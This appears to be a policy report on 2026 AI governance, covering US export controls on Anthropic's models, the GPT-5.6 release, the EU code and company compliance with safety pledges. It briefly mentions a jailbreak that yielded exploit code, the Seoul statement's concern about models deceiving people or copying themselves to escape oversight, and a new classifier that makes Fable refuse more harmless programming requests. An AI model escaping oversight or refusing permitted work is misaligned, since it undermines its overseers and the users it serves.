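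The framework's secrecy causes considerable problems. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that no outside expert can catch the NSA's mistakes, because the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If companies and officials remember the framework differently, the companies have no copy to check. Companies that weren't briefed have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised before the August meeting.

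Secrecy could also hide favouritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials make one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But there are no published criteria for who can be a trusted partner, so a party or company that was refused would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

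Two proposals would address much of this without revealing the tests. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't rely on money from the developers, to act as independent assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

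An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, and a developer could avoid review by building a model just below a public threshold. The second problem is less serious than it sounds, because developers can already avoid review by declining to take part in the present framework.

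## When voluntary arrangements are backed by pressure

A developer can decline to join the American testing framework without breaking any law. Whether that makes the framework voluntary depends on what else happens to a company that declines. The price of refusing a government ranges from nothing to the loss of a product:

| Pressure | What refusal costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Most leading developers never signed Canada's code |
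| Reputation | Bad publicity and awkward questions | Amazon and Microsoft attended the Accord meeting but didn't sign |
| Government contracts | Sales to agencies, and sometimes to their suppliers | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
| Threat of regulation | A higher chance of strict rules or orders later | OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| Existing legal powers | Fines, prosecution or removal from the market | The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

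It also matters whether the government is making an offer or a threat. If it promises lighter inspections to companies that join a scheme, those that stay out are no worse off than before, but if it threatens to take a product off the market, a company that refuses is worse off than if the government had never asked.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials suggested telling the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How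 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration.

The next day, officials told Anthropic to take the models down. A source at the company told Axios that the call came at 1 p.m. Washington time, with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that day. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

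Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also applied inside the United States, because export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. The rule took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

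Commerce eased the controls on 26 June, letting more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Whether the controls were legal

Commerce cited two legal powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export because the product might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Commerce has often sent these letters to companies selling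 chips to China, but it had never before used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

The main dispute is over whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

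Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, since a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Under the export rules, it is not an export to give a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

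*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the government's authority plausible. On this view, an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That could justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to stop them, which was the point the two sides disagreed about. The rule on military intelligence is a poor fit in any case, because it covers a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, and Lutnick also applied it to Canada and Britain. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

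No other department formally reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that, unlike licences, is-informed letters don't need approval from State, Defense and Energy, as S&P Global (2026) reported. His explanation doesn't cover a separate requirement in the 2018 Act for interagency work and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick about that requirement in June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard.

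Kessler denied that the decision was based on Jassy's phone call and said that CAISI does the department's risk assessments. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's findings had little influence.

### The two accounts

Officials say they wanted a fix rather than a ban. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes another official blaming the company's "recklessness", and reports that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the June order.

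The two sides already distrusted each other. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. According to *Washington Post* reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, one of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's report may therefore have determined the timing more than the outcome.

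Anthropic says it told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company says the government helped test Fable and approved its release. The company denies refusing to fix anything and calls the flaw minor. In one case, Amazon's researchers got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit a software vulnerability. Anthropic later found that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

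Anthropic had an incentive to play down the flaw, but other researchers can check this claim by running the same prompts on the same models. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls.

The government's case is stronger than this suggests. If Amazon's researchers could find a small gap within days of the launch, someone else might find a bigger one, and Mythos has hacking abilities that the other eight models lack. Officials may also have had evidence they couldn't publish. These would have been good reasons to demand more testing and a quick fix, but they are weaker reasons for a 90-minute deadline, at least without telling the company what to fix.

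### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three commitments from Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

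It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but as a result Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

These promises are closer to a settlement with a regulator than to ordinary voluntary commitments, because breaking them has legal consequences. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Companies often settle under threat of a penalty, and such agreements can be legitimate, but the company usually knows which rule it is accused of breaking and can contest the case in court. Anthropic, by contrast, faced a disputed legal power while its newest products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Spencer Fane says the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or appeal.

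The pressure probably brought faster results. Anthropic built and deployed the classifier in under three weeks, and might not have prioritised such a narrow fix otherwise. But the safety benefit was small if eight other models could still do what the classifier blocked. Much of the rest was not new, since Anthropic had been giving the government early access to models for nearly two years. The promises of dedicated teams and computing power go further, but their value depends on how much Anthropic provides.

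The controls may also discourage future cooperation. Anthropic had shown Fable to the government before release and still lost it three days after launch. A government has to be able to act on new evidence, but other developers may now see less benefit in sharing their models before release.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. According to a source, the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

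OpenAI agreed, and from 26 June it offered the model to a small group of customers, shared their names with the government and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to the process becoming "the long-term default" but called it the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

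CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the model's release, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the source's description, saying of release decisions that "no such permission is required or granted".

That is legally true, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market. Asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the route in the June order. After that remark, it's hard to call the route purely voluntary. Fear doesn't explain everything OpenAI did, though, because the company had been working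 with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

The delay may have improved the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". This is better evidence of an effect than most testing agreements have produced. But Altman had reason to praise officials who might review the next model, and "many changes" could mean anything from new safeguards to a different list of customers.

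### Purchasing as a lever

A government can also pressure a company as its customer, and may use that pressure to get fewer restrictions on AI. The Pentagon wanted its contracts to let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, after they failed to agree, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The label, which no American business had received before, meant defence contractors could no longer use Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon.

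Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the terms, even though it relied heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove. Investors still valued it at $965 billion that May. A small company that sold mainly to the military would probably have found it harder to refuse.

Buyers can influence companies more gently by publishing their conditions in advance. In 2026, California adopted a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites it as an example of how a standard written for one purpose can shape expectations across a market. The firm expects the federal testing framework to have a similar effect. If most developers take part, those that don't could come under informal pressure or look careless.

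### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A company can refuse to sign and can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, so one that refuses gives up only one way of showing that it complies.

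Signing the code makes it easier to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork. They can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). These benefits are valuable only because non-compliance can lead to fines.

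Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral also signed, but no Chinese developer did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, about ten months before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

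The duties on model developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Even then, the Commission said, its AI Office would start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those weren't enough. These conversations are private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether companies have become more careful since August 2026.

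EU politicians have also shown they will move deadlines. A package of amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, but a developer that dislikes them now has some reason to lobby for a delay.

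### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Political scientists have long argued that industries regulate themselves best when they expect the government to step in if they don't. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and keep severe penalties in reserve. The safety programme that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster provides some evidence of what happens without penalties. King and Lenox (2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it.

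The basic logic fits in one line. A company has a financial reason to keep a promise if

*c* < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L*

where *c* is the cost of keeping the promise, *L* is the cost of the law or order it fears, *p*₁ is the chance of that happening if it breaks the promise, and *p*₂ is the chance if it keeps it. The size of the penalty matters less than people tend to assume. If a company expects the same treatment whatever it does, the difference between the two chances is zero, and even an enormous penalty gives it no reason to cooperate.

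The GPT-5.6 release fits this theory well. OpenAI disliked limiting the release but accepted it because it expected, correctly, that cooperating would get the model out sooner. The Pentagon dispute shows that a credible threat can still fail if the company cares enough about what the government is asking it to give up. It also shows that the theory is about whether companies obey, and obedience improves safety only when the government is asking for something safe.

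The Fable case is more awkward because the government acted before Anthropic could know what would count as cooperating. That made the threat to other companies more believable, but it also suggested that sharing a model early might not protect them. In the formula, it raised both *p*₁ and *p*₂. This gives those companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials and less reason to invest in safeguards that officials might disregard.

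The European code avoids this problem, since developers can read what they have to do. But it is a less direct test of the theory, because the law applies whether or not a developer signs. Meta could refuse without much immediate risk in 2025, because the Commission had no power to fine it for another year. Whether refusing remains low-risk depends on how willing the AI Office is to move from private conversations to formal orders.

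## Whether companies keep their promises

A government can favour companies that keep their promises only if it knows which ones do. Finding out involves three questions that people often confuse: whether the company did what it said, whether outsiders can tell, and whether the promise was the reason. The answers can differ. Anthropic promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and it has one that anybody can read. But it had published the first version eight months earlier, so the promise can't have been the reason. Another company might guard its model weights more carefully because it promised the White House it would, but never tell anyone.

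### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the most thorough check on any of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and 2024. The eight promises are too vague to score directly, so they split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases in the original text. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

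Two of the researchers separately scored the 16 companies on 30 indicators (480 scores each), and the whole team discussed the scores on which they differed. The two agreed 76 percent of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises. The averages are more reliable than the individual scores, some of which could easily have gone the other way.

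The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content | 92% | Companies whose models make no audio or images got full marks |
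| Public reports | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models can do |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared unpublished information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
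| Help with society's major problems | 35% | No company did enough to help citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | No company that develops frontier models got full marks |

To score the commitment on model weights, for example, Wang and colleagues used three indicators: whether the company has security controls specifically for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats to its AI systems, and whether it limits access to the weights to staff who need it. Companies received no credit for general good practice in cybersecurity.

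Anthropic scored two out of three points, or 67 percent. It got one point for security controls, because it had described measures such as requiring two people to take part in sensitive operations, and another for the insider-risk programme in its safety policy. It got no point for limiting access, because it had discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they restrict access to model weights.

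OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67 percent, while Amazon and Google scored 33 percent. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection but scored zero because it hadn't made clear whether it uses such a programme to protect its own AI systems. Eleven companies scored zero, which gives an average of (3 × 67 + 2 × 33) ÷ 16 ≈ 17 percent. The researchers' detailed table shows an average of 23 percent and ten zeros because they gave Palantir full marks there by default, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models.

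The high score for labelling AI content also comes mostly from default marks. Anthropic, for example, got four of its 24 points for labelling audio and images, which its models didn't produce. Among the eight companies whose models did, the average was still 84 percent, higher than for any other commitment.

### Not done or not disclosed

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. The companies never promised to publish how they protect their weights, and they have good reason to keep some details secret, since these could help a thief. Meta's zero therefore doesn't establish that it protected its weights badly. Meta also publicly released the weights of its main models at the time, so it had fewer to protect. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify all the zeros, because at least one company disclosed something for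 each of the three indicators.

Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish. If nobody can find a promised report on a model's limitations, the company has probably broken its promise. OpenAI lost two of its seven points for public reporting because it didn't describe the limitations of its o1 model comprehensively and didn't set out appropriate uses.

Points can also be misleading because the researchers took companies' documents at face value, so a company could earn a point for a security programme that exists mainly on paper. They also gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company undermined it in other ways. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

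Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. Commitments should be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. They should target particular companies or types of company, because it makes little sense to ask a business that hardly develops models to guard model weights. The public should also be able to check the results, for instance by having each company report after six months on what it did about each promise. The company could also explain in that report what it would have done anyway.

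Anthropic comes close to this with a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. The researchers recommend the page as a model for other companies, but they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic has met its commitments.

### Scores from 2026

These scores describe companies as they were in 2024. The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

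These grades can't be compared directly with the 2024 percentages, because the experts used their own standards to judge how safe each company's practices were, whereas Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had done what they promised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, but the index also records facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the risk, such as whether a company has published a framework.

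The reviewers' most serious finding about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors do.

This may conflict with the Seoul commitments, in which all four promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise has no exception for competition. But a company can revise its own thresholds, so it could argue that it is still keeping the promise under its new policy.

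### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks is much easier to check. They had until the Paris summit, which began on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories that month and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group judged the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had published on time.

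Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats IBM and Samsung separately from the other six, because IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, though neither document is a full framework for severe risks.

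| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework, first published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| A framework, first published after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

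xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said it would finish the framework within three months but took about six. Even in 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its decisions about deployment, although the Seoul signatories had promised explicit processes for handling a model that crosses a threshold.

Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. The governments that collected the promises have done little in public to draw attention to this. The update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies signed, but not which ones kept their commitments. Mostly nonprofits and academics track that, and they can't demand documents from a company.

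### Disputed releases

Some disputes are about a particular model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental, and replied that it was keeping its commitments. For someone worried about misuse, the label makes little difference, because the public could already use the model. But neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments specify whether they cover experimental releases.

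OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. That was reasonable, since OpenAI had stronger models by then, but it is a weaker defence under the July 2023 White House commitments. These cover models more powerful overall than the best models of that time, including GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4 at most tasks. OpenAI could still have argued that the release wasn't "significant", a term the commitments don't define.

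xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document the following month. Researchers at rival companies criticised the delay, but xAI had never made the White House commitments, and the transparency promise it made at Seoul doesn't clearly require a report on the day of release. In all three cases people agreed about what the company had published and when. They disagreed about whether it was what the company had promised.

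### The G7 questionnaire and the Accord

When the OECD launched the G7 reporting scheme in February 2025, it announced that companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had pledged to complete the first round. All three submitted substantive answers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, xAI and Mistral, the only other companies based in G7 countries among the nine in the institute's index, submitted nothing. Taking part is voluntary, however, and there is no sign that they had pledged to do so. The companies that answered also did well in the institute's grading, so the scheme mostly collects information from companies that were already relatively open.

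The Accord's first deadline is 31 December 2026, so no company can have missed one yet. Stan reported that the White House publicly posted the six companies' December promises on the social network X.

The institute's summer findings provide a baseline for judging whether the Accord changes anything. Anthropic's safety framework already included commitments to third-party audits, so if it names an auditor in December, it may only be doing what it already planned. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is part of SpaceX. A SpaceX announcement of a well-staffed team by the deadline would be much better evidence that the Accord had an effect. Meta is also worth watching because the reviewers recommended that it set up a way to audit its safety framework.

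### Whether the promise made a difference

Wang and colleagues' scores are weak evidence of whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but two extra months under the commitments probably don't explain the gap. The researchers think the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

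Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, predicts the scores even better. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Inflection signed with the first group of companies but wasn't a Forum member, and scored only 37 percent. Most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, which probably hurt its score. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, so it may have helped its members. But they are also among the richest developers of frontier models, and would probably have had more testing and documentation to show even without the Forum or the White House.

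Companies may also have earned points for work they did before making the promise. The researchers' automated searches covered evidence from the start of 2023, but the first companies signed in July. For example, OpenAI got a point for the bug bounty it had launched in April.

Timing is more informative for the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published their first frameworks, or a draft in xAI's case, in the days before the February 2025 deadline. It's hard to think of a reason other than the deadline for six companies in three countries to do this at the same time. The Seoul commitments probably determined when these documents appeared, and may be why some of them exist at all. This is the clearest evidence so far that a voluntary commitment changed what AI companies did, though publishing a document is much easier for a company than cancelling a model.

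Later improvements are harder to attribute to Seoul. The EU's code of practice and a Californian law now both cover safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation uses the frameworks as a point of reference. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. From 2026, a company may keep its framework up to date because of the law.

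### Evidence from older industries

Researchers can separate the effect of a promise from everything else if they measure companies that made it and companies that didn't, before and after:

effect of the programme ≈ change among members − change among non-members

If members cut their pollution by 20 percent and non-members cut theirs by 30 percent, the programme probably didn't help, even though members can advertise an improvement. This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed at a similar rate without the programme.

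King and Lenox made this kind of comparison and found that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, improved more slowly than other companies. The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling emergencies. But during the years studied, it didn't require outside checks that members followed the codes, and it didn't expel those that fell short.

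The researchers used emissions data that thousands of plants had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for the toxicity of the chemicals and the size and type of plant. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because weak performers can join, benefit from the better reputation and change very little.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later studied the same programme with different methods and estimated that members' plants produced about 16 percent more toxic pollution than comparable plants outside it. But in a separate study they found that membership greatly reduced industrial accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion costs the company itself money, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, we would expect AI companies to be more reliable about preventing a model from attacking their own systems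 than about preventing harm to strangers.

Darnall and Sides (2008) combined the results of earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes, including programmes outside the chemical industry. Overall, participants didn't improve more than non-participants, and they compared especially badly in programmes that let companies monitor themselves. This result is more general than a study of one industry, but the programmes varied a good deal, and companies chose whether to join. A company expecting trouble with its emissions might have joined for the good publicity, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

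The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that works. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s.

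Every American operator belongs to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation also became stricter after the accident, and the operators gained experience. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. It also had help from a regulator that could close a plant if its operator ignored its peers.

These analogies have limits. The chemical studies used emissions figures that every large plant had to report by law, and there is no equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI company's practices are. The studies also had thousands of plants to examine, whereas nearly all the leading American AI developers have made some promise to a government, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The main developers that didn't sign at Seoul are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which work under different laws. Neither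 of these two has published a framework, but Z.ai, which did sign, hasn't published one either.

Nuclear operators also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and another accident at any plant could have threatened the whole industry. AI companies compete fiercely and may profit if a rival has an accident. When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI's stayed available.

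### What goes with compliance

All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study described their models' capabilities, while only two could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. This fits the idea that companies are more likely to keep precise promises, but describing what a product can do is also good advertising. The disputed releases provide better support for exact wording. If the White House commitments had required a report on the day the public first got access to a model, Google could not have relied on the word "experimental".

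Companies rushed to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, which is strong evidence that deadlines matter, at least when the promise is to produce a document. A deadline isn't enough by itself, since six of the 16 original signatories still had no proper framework at the end of 2025. But it did make their failure obvious, whereas a promise without a deadline, such as prioritising research on bias, has no clear point at which a company has broken it.

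**Outside checking.** Participants in environmental programmes did worst where they monitored themselves, and nuclear operators accepted inspections by people who knew how to run a reactor. There is less direct evidence for AI. Scorecards based on public documents mainly encourage companies to publish. The Accord's auditors could do better if they see how the controls work in practice.

Responsible Care had no significant sanctions during the years King and Lenox studied, while the nuclear institute had several. The two industries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that sanctions make companies more likely to keep their promises, but Mistral's behaviour also fits that pattern. It published no framework after Seoul and didn't answer the G7 questionnaire, yet it signed the EU's code of practice, which helps companies comply with a law that carries fines.

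A bad grade in front of peers can serve as a sanction instead of a fine, and nuclear executives seem to have cared a great deal about getting one. The British and South Korean governments could try something similar by publishing a list of which Seoul signatories have a framework and which don't, and updating it before each summit.

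## What governments promise one another

Governments made promises to one another at the same summits where they collected promises from companies. They made them in declarations, which governments endorse publicly without taking on any legal duty. A treaty does create duties under international law, and in many countries the legislature has to approve it first. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but none of the summit texts is.

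Governments can agree to a declaration quickly, while treaties usually take years. EU officials classed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 as a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The European Commission discussed drafts with member states three times in January and sent them the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit. Officials then asked the member states' ambassadors to confirm their agreement and let the Council approve the statement in writing, without a meeting.

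Signing a declaration signals a government's intentions to voters, allies and companies, but only weakly, because signing is easy. Outsiders can learn more from a refusal, since refusing annoys the host. Declarations also help set an agenda. For example, a civil servant who wants money for testing models can point to a sentence the prime minister has endorsed. Declarations also get officials from different countries used to working together, which should help if an emergency ever forces them to.

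### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, on purpose or by accident. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and each developing policies to deal with them. They also resolved to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. Phrases like "as appropriate" appear throughout the declaration, so it would be hard for a government to break it.

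The next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, produced the most specific promise in the series. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two dangers: models that help non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. China took part in the discussions but didn't sign.

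France hosted that next summit in Paris and renamed it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries endorsed a statement that was mostly about making AI accessible, sustainable and useful at work. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, China signed this time but the United States and Britain refused.

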